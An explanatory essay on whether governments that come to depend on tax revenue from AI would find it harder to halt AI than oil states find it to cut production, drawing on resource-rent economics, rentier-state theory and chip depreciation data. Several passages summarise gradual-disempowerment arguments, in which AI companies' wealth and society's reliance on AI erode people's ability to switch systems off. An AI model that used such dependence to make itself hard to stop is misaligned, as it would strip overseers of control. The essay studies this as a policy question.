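# Oil revenue and AI revenue: is it harder for a government to halt AI than to cut oil production?

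## How governments earn money from oil and from AI, and what withdrawing AI can mean

Oil revenue is the money a government receives from the extraction and sale of petroleum on its territory. AI revenue is the money it receives because companies build, run or use artificial intelligence. Oil pays for most government spending in some countries, and political scientists have studied the effects of that dependence for half a century. Several writers now expect AI to put other governments in a similar position. The Intelligence Curse, an online essay, compares states that would live on corporate taxes from AI companies with states that live on oil. Such a government might no longer be able to afford to switch AI off, even if it had good reason to. Oil exporters do sometimes cut production, however. Whether a government could do the same with AI depends partly on the kind of income AI produces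 and partly on what "switching off" covers.

### Rent and quasi-rent

Economists use the word rent for income above the minimum needed to persuade someone to do the work. In an example from Boadway and Keen (2009), *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design*, the rent on a barrel of oil is whatever the seller receives above the lowest payment that would still have brought it to market. Resource rent is therefore what a natural resource earns beyond the full cost of producing it. That full cost includes a normal return on capital, which is the return investors require at that level of risk.

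The full cost also includes failed searches. Boadway and Keen imagine a company that spends $10 million exploring for a deposit and has a one in ten chance of finding it. A find sells for $160 million and, for simplicity, costs nothing to extract. Ten attempts cost $100 million and yield one find on average, so the resource rent is $60 million per find. A government can take that $60 million from the successful company and exploration still breaks even on average. If it takes the full $150 million that the company made after paying for its own search, nobody has a reason to look for oil again.

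Once the company has found the oil, its exploration money is spent whatever happens next, so the whole $160 million is now quasi-rent, which is what an investment already made earns beyond its running costs. The company will keep producing as long as tax leaves it some of that money, so a government can take far more than the true rent without reducing this year's output. Boadway and Keen describe how this tempts governments to promise low taxes before the investment, when the company can still walk away, and to break the promise afterwards, when it can't. Some investors expect this and decide not to invest.

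The same thing can happen with a data center, the building that houses the chips AI runs on. Suppose one costs $100 million, lasts five years and takes in $30 million a year more than it spends on electricity and staff. That $30 million is quasi-rent. An investor who requires a 10 percent annual return needs about $26 million of it each year to recover the investment and earn that return, which leaves a true rent of less than $4 million. If a government taxed away $20 million a year, the owner would keep the machines on, because $10 million is better than nothing. But no one would build a replacement. For those five years the government would appear to be collecting a large rent, when most of the revenue was money needed to pay for the next data center.

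### What kind of income AI profits are

It is not yet clear which of these describes AI profits, but there is a decent case that they are rent. Boadway and Keen trace rents outside the resource sector to protected intellectual property, superior management, good locations and barriers to competition, and a leading AI company may have more than one of these. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, think that concentration in the AI market may produce substantial monopoly rents, and that scarce inputs, such as datasets nobody can replicate, may be another source of rent. Wossnig (2026) bases the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* on the split between a competitive return on machines, which anyone can reproduce, and a rent that goes to whoever owns the AI's intellectual property.

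But a high profit is weak evidence of rent. Korinek and Lockwood warn against confusing true rents, which are returns that investors could expect in advance to exceed what they required, with quasi-rents, which only repay earlier investment and its risk. If ten laboratories each try a new kind of model and one succeeds, the winner's accounts will look like those of the lucky oil explorer. *Can AI companies become profitable*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses public reporting on the finances of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to estimate that about 30 percent of the revenue from its GPT-5 model was left after the cost of computing. That figure subtracts only one running cost, and the surplus would point to rent only if it was also enough to repay the research behind the model.

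AI may also leave little profit to tax. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that competition from open models, which anyone can download and run, pushes prices down toward the cost of serving one more request, while the fixed costs of infrastructure and talent stay enormous. At that price, companies have no surplus over running costs to tax and cannot recover what they spent on training. A 30 percent margin on GPT-5 suggests that competition had not pushed OpenAI's prices that low, so the argument is better read as a warning about where prices may go.

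Whether AI income is rent or a normal return on capital matters to a treasury because tax systems treat the two differently. Korinek and Lockwood point out that corporate taxes let companies deduct depreciation and interest, which comes close to exempting the normal return and leaves largely rent in the tax base. A huge AI industry that earned only a normal return could therefore pay rather little corporate tax. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) gives a formula for what happens when AI rent replaces normal capital income. If the income replaced is a share *s* of the economy's value added and labor's share is unchanged, public revenue as a share of value added changes by (*t*ᵣ − *t*ₖ) × *s*, where *t*ᵣ is the tax rate on the rent and *t*ₖ is the rate on normal capital income. So AI rents help the budget only if the government taxes them more heavily than the income they displace.

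### The rentier state

A rentier state gets most of its income from rents, usually from oil, and little from taxing its people. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, applying it to countries that regularly receive large rents from abroad. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, made the definition stricter: rents predominate in the economy, they come from outside, only a few people take part in generating them, and the government is their main recipient. Beblawi also argued that citizens who pay virtually no taxes demand less of a say in government, the claim that made the idea famous. Giacomo Luciani, who edited the 1987 collection *The Rentier State* with Beblawi for IAI, an Italian institute of international affairs, distinguished production states from allocation states, whose central task is to distribute income rather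 than to raise it from a productive economy. Some scholars now call the Gulf economies "post-rentier", though a paper from the Belfer Center (2026) maintains that the rentier model still applies. The requirement that rents come from outside makes the definition awkward to apply to AI, because Beblawi held that rent earned at home, however large, is only a transfer within a productive economy. By that test, a government that taxes AI companies selling mostly to its own citizens is not a rentier state, while one whose companies sell AI to the whole world comes closer to being one.

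### How the money reaches the treasury

Governments have had a long time to work out how to collect from oil, and Boadway and Keen describe the main instruments:

- A royalty is a charge on each barrel or on its value. The company owes it from the first day of production, whether or not it makes a profit. In law it is usually a payment to the owner of the oil, and outside the United States the owner is almost always the state.
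- Profit taxes include the ordinary corporate tax and special taxes on petroleum. A tax designed to reach only rent may wait until the project has recovered its costs with interest. Staff at the IMF, the International Monetary Fund, note that such a tax would in theory leave investment and operating decisions as they were.
- Under a production share, the company first keeps enough oil to cover its costs and then divides the rest with the government.
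- A state company, or a state shareholding in a private one, pays dividends.

Some governments also auction the right to drill and collect part of the money before anyone has found oil. These differences in timing matter to a government considering cutting production. Royalties stop the day the wells close. A rent tax on a young field may not have started to bring in money, in which case closing the field loses no rent tax this year, though it may lose a good deal in later years. The government has already collected any upfront auction payments.

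Governments collect most of their AI revenue through taxes that existed before AI. Developers, chip makers, data-center operators and the companies that use AI all pay corporate tax on their profits. Shareholders pay capital gains tax when they sell shares at a profit, and employees pay income tax on their salaries and stock awards. Data centers pay property tax, often to a county or a town, and sometimes a tax on electricity. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that lawmakers in Virginia approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centers use. A government can also charge export fees on chips or AI services.

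AI revenue would most resemble oil revenue if governments held shares in AI companies. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from the US senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund. As an owner, the state would then gain from dividends and rising share prices, as it does from the dividends of a national oil company. Other proposals would tax computing hardware or tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. Korinek and Lockwood treat a hardware tax as a tax on capital, which discourages building, and a token tax on final consumers as a kind of sales tax.

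The last channel is the broadest and the hardest to trace. If AI makes the whole economy more productive, sales taxes, income taxes and taxes on the profits of ordinary companies all bring in more. But AI could also reduce tax revenue. Korinek and Lockwood expect that AI able to do most human work would erode revenue from taxes on wages, which rich countries rely on most. Part of what a treasury counts as AI revenue would then only replace money it used to collect from workers.

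Where the owners live also determines which of these channels work. In Wossnig's simulation, a country that imports its AI pays the rent abroad as a license fee. Corporate taxes and taxes on computing largely miss that fee. Only a levy at the source, such as a tax on digital sales or on the outgoing payment, captures it. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is familiar from other digital businesses.

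### Four ways to withdraw AI

Withdrawal of AI means any government decision that takes AI out of use or stops its advance. These decisions differ greatly, and each has a rough counterpart in oil.

| Withdrawal | What the government stops | Nearest oil decision | What can go on earning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | One model or a few models | Closing one field | All other models |
| Cap | Use above a set amount, or for certain purposes | A production quota | Use within the limit |
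| Freeze | Development of more capable models | A ban on exploration | Models already in service |
| Halt | AI systems generally, including those in daily use | Ending production | Nothing that requires AI to run |

Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that the AI company Anthropic recalled two models in June 2026 after a US government order and restored them within weeks. Perez also describes a September 2026 proposal that goes part of the way toward a freeze. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories and for coordinated checkpoints as models grow more capable, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Under this scheme, companies would continue developing AI, but at an agreed pace.

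The pairs in the table do not match exactly. An exploration ban costs little at first, because existing fields keep producing until they run down. An AI freeze also leaves existing products on sale, but models lose their earning power when better ones appear, not through depletion. Whether better ones appear depends on whether developers in other countries have frozen too. A production quota can partly pay for itself if it raises the world price. Boadway and Keen cite OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, as the familiar case of governments with that kind of control over supply. A cap on AI would raise the price of the remaining supply only if customers could not buy AI elsewhere.

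Any of the four kinds of withdrawal can be temporary or permanent, and that may matter as much as which kind it is. When oil companies close a well that could still produce and intend to reopen it, they call this a shut-in. For AI, Perez surveyed forty governance instruments and found that only seven had binding requirements to stop and none fully specified when operation may resume. A finance ministry cannot estimate the cost of a stop without knowing when it will end.

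The claim that a government "cannot give up AI" is therefore hard to assess unless it is clear what kind of withdrawal it means. A recall might have no noticeable effect on a state's budget, and the state might manage under a freeze for some years but still be unable to afford a halt. Similarly, the fact that oil states survive production quotas is evidence about the effects of caps, but much weaker evidence about the effects of ending production.

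### The fiscal ledger

One sum makes it possible to compare all these decisions:

**Net fiscal cost = revenue lost during the stop + revenue lost for good afterwards + compensation and support paid − revenue that returns or is kept for later**

Revenue lost during the stop includes every source described above, from royalties or corporate tax to the sales taxes lost when the economy is less productive. Revenue is lost for good when customers do not return, companies have moved abroad, or a closure has damaged wells. Compensation and support go to owners with a legal claim, workers who lose their jobs, and towns that depended on the industry. The amount to subtract includes revenue from oil that stays in the ground and is sold later. For AI, it includes taxes on whatever replaces AI, such as taxes on the wages of people who go back to doing the work.

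The question is fiscal, so any serious harm from AI and any political influence its owners have count only where they change one of the four amounts. If owners use their influence to win a generous settlement, the compensation rises. If stopping AI prevents a disaster, the money that disaster would have cost the treasury counts. This calculation can therefore omit overwhelming reasons for a government to stop an AI system.

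A government can measure its loss from stopping production in two ways. The cash cost is the money missing from the budget during the stop. The wealth cost is the amount by which the stop reduces the present value of all future public revenue, meaning what that revenue is worth today. In present-value terms, the government's total loss is the wealth cost plus what it pays in compensation and support.

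Suppose an oil field would bring the treasury $100 million a year for ten years. The government closes it for one year, and the field then produces for an extra year at the end, at the same price and with no damage to the wells. The cash cost is $100 million. But the treasury gets another $100 million ten years later, which at an interest rate of 5 percent is worth about $61 million today, so the wealth cost is about $39 million. A government that discounts the future at 15 percent, perhaps because lenders charge it that much, values the later payment at about $25 million, so its wealth cost is about $75 million. A government that cannot borrow at all has to make up the full $100 million this year, however much oil it still has in the ground.

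## Three views on whether AI is harder to give up than oil

Few writers have tried to work out these costs for a halt to AI. Those who compare AI with oil mostly ask what will happen to citizens once governments no longer need their taxes, while those who write about AI and public revenue mostly ask what to tax. Their work provides premises for three possible answers. AI could be harder for a government to give up than oil, because more of its income would depend on AI and less of that income would remain after a halt. It could be easier, because governments collect so little revenue from AI. Or oil could be a poor guide, because most countries will never have a position in AI like Saudi Arabia's in oil.

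### The case that AI is harder to give up

The comparison with oil is best known from *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published in 2025. They argue that governments pay for schools and honest courts because citizens pay taxes and can remove a government that fails them. They expect this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most paid work better than people do. Workers would then earn little and pay little tax, so governments would get no return on money spent on people. Drago and Laine use "the intelligence curse" to mean this loss of any incentive to invest in people. They suggest testing for it by checking whether a diversified country's sources of revenue have started to look like those of Norway or Saudi Arabia.

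Drago's first essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, now carries a note that it is out of date, but it compares AI with oil at some length. In both versions the worry is about schools, wages and welfare. Neither concludes that a government would be unable to switch AI off. That conclusion needs premises from other writers as well:

1. Once AI does most of the work, governments will live mainly on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use their products. Drago and Laine expect this, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar prediction.
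2. Governments protect whatever pays them. *When Capital Buys Intelligence*, an online essay that likens AI laboratories to oil wells, suggests that governments could cater to AI companies to keep them profitable and paying tax.
3. An oil state has a reason to build up other industries, because oil will run out or lose its buyers. A state that lives on AI has no such reason, Drago argues, because AI does not run out.
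4. Oil keeps its value whatever its owner does, but the owner of an AI model must keep spending or fall behind. A reader made this point in a comment on Drago's essay.
5. Resource revenue comes in episodes, while AI revenue is continuous and grows with use. This contrast comes from Li and Zhao (2026), in *Structural Dissolution*.
6. Businesses and public services come to rely on AI, so a halt would reduce every other tax too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the reliance, and *AI and the Economy* (2026) makes the link between AI and the wider tax base.

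A government that depends on AI for revenue would lose more by halting AI than an oil state would by ending oil production, and would have more trouble recovering.

Of these writers, Kulveit and colleagues come closest to the question of halting AI. Most governments now need a productive population because it supplies their tax revenue. As AI produces more of the output, a government depends less on its people's skills and more on AI systems and the profits they generate. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice this and stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, while every state would fear falling behind its rivals. Taxing AI to pay citizens an income might make things worse, because citizens would depend on the state and give it economic leverage over them. Halting AI would then cut off the money people live on,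 so even a well-meaning government would have a reason to keep it running.

Taxes proposed as a remedy can have the same effect. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing tokens, repeats the warning about rentier states and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. But a treasury that taxed every token would have a direct interest in people using more of them.

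Nineteenth-century Peru is a precedent for a government becoming dependent on one source of revenue. In defending their series, Drago and Laine quote the sociologist Miguel Centeno on Peru's government, which relied on income from guano, the seabird droppings that farmers abroad bought as fertilizer. It abolished other taxes, borrowed heavily and put off modernizing its tax system. A British observer wrote at the time that a wise government would have treated the money as temporary. A state that let its income tax system decay while it relied on AI revenue would be in a similar position. If it then halted AI, it would lose that revenue and have no working tax system to replace it.

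But Peru also weakens one of the premises. Drago argues that climate change and cheap renewable energy force oil states to look for other income, whereas each AI model is better than the last, so nobody will ever need to move on: "once we have it, it's here to stay." Guano was plainly going to run out, so the Peruvian government had the reason to diversify that Drago thinks an AI state would lack, and it did not act on it. The claim that AI is here to stay is plausible for the world as a whole, but much less so for one country's AI revenue, which could disappear if a company abroad built a better model. A finance ministry that understood this would want other sources of income even if it never intended to halt AI.

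The commenter who said that an AI owner must keep spending was arguing against Drago. A rentier collects money without much effort. An AI company with many competitors has to put everything it earns into the next model, so on this account neither the company nor the state that taxes it can live like a rentier. A pause would then do more damage, because rivals would move ahead during it, but there would also be less income to lose, because a company that spends everything on staying ahead has little profit left to tax. The argument that AI is harder to give up than oil therefore requires a market with enough competition to make a pause damaging, but with profits still large enough to fund a state.

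Li and Zhao contrast AI revenue with resource revenue as part of a proposal that regional governments pool local data, train AI models on it and sell access. They call the resulting income "token fiscal flows". Using a model produces data that improves it, and the better model attracts more use. The income arrives with every interaction, grows as the model improves, comes from many users at once and can be earned abroad. Li and Zhao describe the revenue of resource regions as episodic, exposed to commodity prices and limited by what can be extracted.

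Li and Zhao's worked example is an imagined ski region that earns its income in three or four months of the year. An oil field produces all year, so "episodic" describes oil's price better than its output. Oil and AI still differ in growth, because pumping a barrel leaves less oil for next year, while serving a customer may improve the model. If that is right, a government that halted AI would lose this year's revenue and also the improvement that would have raised revenue later. Li and Zhao offer a theory and this example, with no accounts from a real region, and they do not discuss halting.

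The premise about dependence is probably the most important to the argument. If AI enlarges the whole tax base, as *AI and the Economy* argues, a halt would shrink it again. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why a halt might be painful. Where finance, logistics, medicine or communications rely on AI, an organization can keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off and still find it very hard to do, because it has no substitute.

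AI differs from oil in a way that none of these writers mentions. An oil exporter that cuts production loses sales, but it can keep enough oil for its own cars and power stations, so most of the shortage falls on customers abroad. A government that halts AI takes it away from its own hospitals, banks and shops. It then collects less tax, because their profits, their employees' pay and their customers' spending all fall. Sienicki and Sienicki do not regard these losses as inevitable. A government could reduce them by preparing years ahead, with independent backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed plans for the changeover.

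The answer also depends on when the government acts. One critic of Drago and Laine objects that economic pressures of this kind are weak and slow, and that people are more likely to lose control through AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. Drago and Laine reply that coups and lobbying become much easier once people no longer matter to the economy, and that calendar time may be the wrong measure of how fast such pressures work. But the critic's point about speed matters for halting, because the argument for "harder" applies to a government that already depends on AI revenue. It gives little reason to think that a government would struggle to impose a freeze today, before that dependence has formed.

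### The case that AI is easier to give up

Nobody seems to have made the opposite case as a whole. It has to come from writers who were arguing about taxation, most of them about whether AI needs new taxes, and none of them says that a government could afford to halt AI. Put together, their claims run as follows:

1. The treasury takes little from AI. Gardner (2026), in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, finds that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla paid only a small fraction of their 2025 US profits in federal income tax.
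2. If the treasury takes little of the profit, most of the loss from a halt falls on shareholders. No source states this outright. The nearest support is in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), which describes how lightly the United States taxes the owners of capital.
3. The tax system still rests on labor. Brookings' *Future tax policy* reports that most US federal tax revenue comes from it, and ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, argues that this will continue.
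4. Data centers stay where they are once companies have built them. Again no source says so directly, but TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) describes a state whose tax policy makes most sense if its lawmakers believe it.

A government could halt AI at a modest cost to its budget, while an oil state that owns its oil would lose most of its income if it halted production. The data centers would still be standing, so the government could let them reopen later and tax them again.

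It is easy to overstate how little treasuries take from AI. Gardner's four companies also sell advertising, groceries and cars, so their tax bills are weak evidence of how much tax AI yields. Gardner attributes much of the tax saving to a 2025 law that lets companies deduct the cost of equipment and research at once. Under such a law, a company will pay little tax while it is building as fast as it can and may pay much more when it stops. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that opposes special taxes on data centers, expects existing taxes on corporate income, capital gains and property to capture most of any unusually high return from AI. Gardner could be right about the years of rapid building and the Tax Foundation about later years. Congress could also decide to take more. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) lists special taxation and even nationalization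 among the options if AI produces windfall profits.

A better argument that AI is easier to give up than oil comes from the Axios article, which reports modeling by the Budget Lab at Yale. The Budget Lab expects an AI boom to improve the federal budget by less than past booms did, because it would shift income from workers, whom the United States taxes fairly heavily, to the owners of machines and software, whom it taxes lightly. If so, a halt would shift some income back to workers, and the treasury would collect more tax on it.

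A simple example shows the limits of this. Suppose AI does work worth $100 and the government collects 15 percent of that, where it used to collect 30 percent of the wages people earned for the same work. If people take up half of the work again after a halt, the treasury collects $15 from their wages and loses nothing. If they do only $40 worth, it collects $12 and is $3 short. The treasury breaks even when the share of the work that returns to people equals the tax rate on AI income divided by the tax rate on wages. This calculation leaves out support for businesses that fail in the meantime. The result also depends on how much of AI's work people used to do, because tasks that became affordable only with AI would stop and the government would lose the tax on them.

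The claim about labor may hold only for now. According to ITIF, the tax base would erode only if labor's share of income fell far and stayed low for many years, which is unlikely because people who lose their jobs to AI will find others. Korinek and Lockwood study what happens if they don't. If the owners of capital receive a share *α* of output, workers receive 1 − *α*, and a tax on wages at rate *t* raises *t*(1 − *α*) of output. As *α* approaches one, that amount approaches zero whatever the tax rate. Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing consumption. But people would pay for much of that consumption with income from AI, received directly or through government benefits, so a government that taxed neither labor nor AI could still depend on AI for most of its revenue.

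ITIF and Korinek and Lockwood describe different economies. The argument that AI is easier to give up than oil holds in a country where AI is one large industry among many, but not in an economy where AI does nearly all the work, which is the situation Drago and Laine have in mind. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two views is about which period they describe.

The premise about shareholders also has a weakness. As Axios notes, Americans hold much of their capital in retirement accounts and charitable endowments. This is one reason the treasury collects so little from that capital, but it also means the shareholders who would lose from a halt include future pensioners, universities and hospitals, some of whom would ask the government for help.

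Finally, Virginia's policy supports only part of the argument. The state introduced a tax on data centers' electricity but kept its tax incentives for building them. Subsidizing construction and then taxing operation makes sense if owners can't move their buildings. But TaxProf Blog points out that the incentives also cover replacement property. Owners have to replace their chips every few years, and they can put the new ones elsewhere. The Tax Foundation warns that federal taxes on data centers could push investment overseas in this way. A government can probably count on the building staying, but it can be much less sure that the owner will install the next generation of equipment there.

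### The case that oil is the wrong comparison

Both of these cases treat the oil exporter as the natural yardstick. A third group of arguments rejects it:

1. Oil comes only from the places where it lies, while companies offer AI as something any country can grow. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, name this as a limit of their own comparison between the two.
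2. A country finds oil, but people have to make computing power, and keep making it. This objection comes from an essayist who had applied the resource curse to computing power and wanted to test the idea.
3. Most countries buy AI from foreign companies, so they resemble oil importers. This follows from the market that Yew and colleagues describe and from the way Wossnig models a country whose AI belongs to a foreign company.

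Conclusion: the record of oil exporters says little about whether most governments could give up AI.

Yew and colleagues study "sovereign AI", the data centers, cloud services and language models that companies sell as a way for a country to control its own technology. They compare these deals with the agreements that American and British oil companies made in the Middle East before governments there nationalized their oil. In both, a foreign company promises modernity and national strength, and the government gives up some control in return. But the oil companies wanted access to a country's oil, while AI companies want to sell the country a product.

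Yew and colleagues do not think this difference defeats the comparison. In their view, a company that presents itself as bringing a resource can hide what it takes from its customers. They also attribute the idea that every country can grow AI to the way companies frame it. The chip maker Nvidia likens data centers to power stations that turn data and energy into AI, but those data centers run on Nvidia's chips. A country that "grows" its own AI this way still depends on a foreign supplier. It is more like an oil-producing country in the 1930s than like Saudi Arabia today, because the industry is on its soil but much of the control is elsewhere.

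For a government's budget, a country that imports oil is usually a more useful comparison than one that exports it. An importer that banned oil would have no royalties to lose, but it would lose the taxes on everything its trucks, factories and farms could no longer do. Similarly, corporate tax largely misses foreign-owned AI in Wossnig's simulation, so a halt would cost the importing country almost no corporate tax revenue. The losses would come through the wider economy instead. Whether such a country can afford a halt then depends on how useful AI is and how quickly people can replace it, not on whether the government lives on rent.

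In the simulation, the foreign owner reinvests its profits in the host country and gradually buys up the capital there, until it holds well over half. The longer a government waited to halt AI, the more of the businesses it disrupted would belong to foreign investors, some of whom might have a legal claim to compensation. Wossnig concludes that a good tax should slow this change in ownership as well as raise money.

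The essayist's objection is that computing power is made, whereas oil is found. Resource money is supposed to do harm because a country does not choose to have oil. The wealth arrives unearned, and people compete to capture it instead of producing something. Computing power comes from decades of deliberate research and investment, so it should not cause the same harm. But the essayist almost immediately doubts this objection. Moore's law, the long and regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is a human achievement, but it also looks like something that any civilization resembling ours would almost inevitably have produced. The essay is openly speculative. It discusses how cheap computing draws talent away from other fields and does not address public budgets.

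The doubt is reasonable when applied to a single government. Most finance ministries have no more influence over the world's supply of chips than over the location of oil fields, and either can arrive as a windfall. But for a government considering a halt, where the asset came from matters less than what keeps it valuable. Unlike an oil field, which lasts with little spending, chips lose their value without constant renewal, whether or not anyone could have prevented their invention.

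Drago's general answer to objections of this kind is that AGI would create incentives like those of the resource curse even if it did not behave like a resource. On this view, how a government treats its people depends on whether its money comes from them or from a few companies.

Drago and Laine quote the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl in support. She argues that states with the same source of revenue come to resemble each other, but her account also includes how a state collects and spends its money. It starts from the particular features of petroleum, including its tax structure and how far its equipment can serve other purposes. By that standard, one cannot dismiss the differences between oil and AI as merely physical. A government that owns an oil field collects its money differently from one that taxes a private company's profits, so Karl would expect the two states to develop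 differently.

Another critic doubts the resource curse itself, and argues that Norway and the Congo, the usual examples of success and failure, differ in too many ways to prove anything about oil or institutions. This objection is serious for predictions about poverty and democracy but less so for the question of halting, which depends only on governments being reluctant to cut off a large part of their income. In a comparison that Drago quotes, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, but Oman used it to expand public services while Equatorial Guinea's rulers kept most of it for themselves. Neither would have found it easy to stop producing oil, and Oman might have found it harder because so many of its people relied on the services it funded.

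The three views part on four questions:

- Does stopping AI only postpone the income from it, as leaving oil in the ground can, or does it destroy that income?
- How much of a government's revenue depends on AI, including the taxes that AI adds or removes in the rest of the economy?
- Who owns the AI business, and how much of the loss from a stop would fall on the treasury and how much on private owners at home and abroad?
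- Can the business move to another country, and who gains if one government stops while the others carry on?

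## What is lost while production stops

A government that stops oil production may only be postponing its income, because the oil stays in the ground, whereas an idle data center stores up nothing to sell later. Much of the argument that AI is harder to give up than oil depends on this difference, which is roughly right when one country stops alone. But postponing oil sales costs more than it first appears to, and if the whole world stopped AI together, most of the lasting loss from AI could disappear.

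### Oil left in the ground

The American economist Harold Hotelling asked in 1931 how fast the owner of an exhaustible resource should sell it. What counts for the owner is the net price, which is the sale price minus the cost of extraction. Suppose a barrel sells for $60 and costs $20 to extract, so its net price is $40, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. An owner who sells today and saves the $40 has $42 in a year.
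2. An owner who waits gets next year's net price instead.
3. If owners expect less than $42 next year, they sell more oil now. Today's price falls, and because less oil remains for next year, next year's price rises.
4. If they expect more than $42, they hold oil back. Today's price rises and next year's falls.
5. Owners stop shifting sales between the two years only when next year's net price is exactly $42.

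The same argument applies to every later year, so the net price grows at the rate of interest. This is Hotelling's rule, *p*ₜ = *p*₀ × (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *p*₀ is today's net price, *r* is the interest rate and *t* is the number of years. If extraction still costs $20 next year, the market price only has to rise from $60 to $62.

Where the rule holds, a government that takes a fixed share of net income loses no wealth by stopping production for a year, because next year's $42 is worth exactly $40 today. However, it has to go without the cash for that year.

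*Oil Prices and Production*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, points out that Hotelling assumed owners can move production freely between periods. Oil wells don't allow this. *Hotelling under Pressure* (Anderson, Kellogg and Salant, 2018) shows that output from existing wells in Texas did not respond to the price of oil, while drilling responded strongly. The paper attributes this to reservoir pressure, which limits how fast oil can flow and falls as oil comes out. Owners typically produce at that limit, so their real choice is when to drill. The paper therefore derives a modified Hotelling rule for the revenue from drilling minus its cost.

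A reopened well cannot release all the postponed barrels at once. Suppose a field's output falls by 8 percent a year as the pressure drops, and the government closes the field for two years. When the field reopens, it resumes at its old rate, about 17 percent above what it would have been producing by then. The postponed barrels come out as that extra 17 percent over the rest of the field's life, and recovering half of them takes almost nine years. A ban on new drilling is a cheaper way to postpone oil, because the owner postpones the cost of the wells along with the income from them.

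Closing a well can also damage it. Water may move into the surrounding rock, wax and mineral scale can block the pipe, and idle equipment corrodes. Many wells recover, and some flow faster for a while because pressure has built up around them, but an old well that barely covered its costs may never reopen. The owner also has to pay for inspections, repairs and security while the well is closed. Even if the owner is a private company, a government that taxes net income bears part of those costs through lower tax revenue.

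Demand for oil may also fall before the delayed barrels are sold. Hotelling's owner is content to wait because the net price is rising. If electric cars and cheap renewable energy push the price down instead, oil will sell for less the later it is extracted, and a stop delays all of it. Drago gave this prospect as a reason for oil states to develop other industries. It is also a reason for them not to assume that oil left in the ground will keep its value.

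### What an idle data center keeps

Some of an AI company's assets lose little during a stop. Model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, cost almost nothing to keep, and Anthropic returned the two models it recalled in June 2026 to service within weeks. Buildings last for decades. A grid connection may gain value during a stop, since Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* lists limited power as one reason old chips are still profitable. But an electricity company might give unused capacity to another customer.

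Most of the money spent on a data center goes into equipment, which holds its value less well than the building while idle. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, uses a rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of spending on a new data center and the equipment for the other three quarters. The equipment earns money by the hour, and computing time lost while the chips are off can't be sold later.

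If chips wore out through use, the owner could make up for lost hours later. A chip good for 50,000 hours of work would have as many left after a two-year stop as before it, so a data center would be rather like an oil field. The comparison therefore depends on whether owners retire chips because use has worn them out or for some other reason.

Operators seldom retire AI chips because the chips have failed. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reviews the record for GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI computing. Google's cloud service shut down its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight, though the chips still worked. A widely repeated failure rate of 9 percent a year comes from Meta's count of interruptions while it trained its Llama 3 model, but most GPU memory errors clear after a restart. On Delta, an American research supercomputer,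 operators replaced only 0.36 percent of A100 chips and 0.82 percent of the newer H100s a year.

Owners retire chips mainly because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. Chips and models lose earning power as better ones appear, and this obsolescence continues while a chip is switched off. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which proposes building AI systems from discarded hardware, tracked second-hand prices on eBay. By March 2026, a V100 cost $60, which was 99.4 percent below its 2018 release price, a fall of about 48 percent a year. The A100, released in 2020, had lost 84.2 percent, or about 27 percent a year.

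Resale prices may exaggerate how fast a chip's income falls, because a buyer also pays less for a chip with fewer years left. Tom's Hardware reports that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has signed contracts that run into 2029 for A100s, which are older chips. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, which sells data on computing prices, suggests this may be because models that anyone can download are cheap to run, and demand for them keeps older chips useful. CoreWeave has an interest in its chips lasting, but the signed contracts are solid evidence that old chips can still earn something. They don't show that the chips earn nearly as much as they did when new. Zeoli thinks both sides of the debate underestimate how long the hardware lasts, but still finds that a chip earns most of its money early.

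Model weights lose earning power in the same way, although the file never changes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) measures how fast the rental value of a single model version declines with age. Since a model cannot wear out, any decline must come from obsolescence, which the study attributes to rival developers' releases. It also notes that national statisticians normally assume software loses 33 to 55 percent of its value a year. AI may well be at the fast end of that range. Stewart (2026) writes in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

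A country that stopped alone would also return to a more crowded market. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued through a two-year stop, the world would be adding about six times as much capacity each quarter by the end, and the country's idle chips would make up a much smaller share of the world's total.

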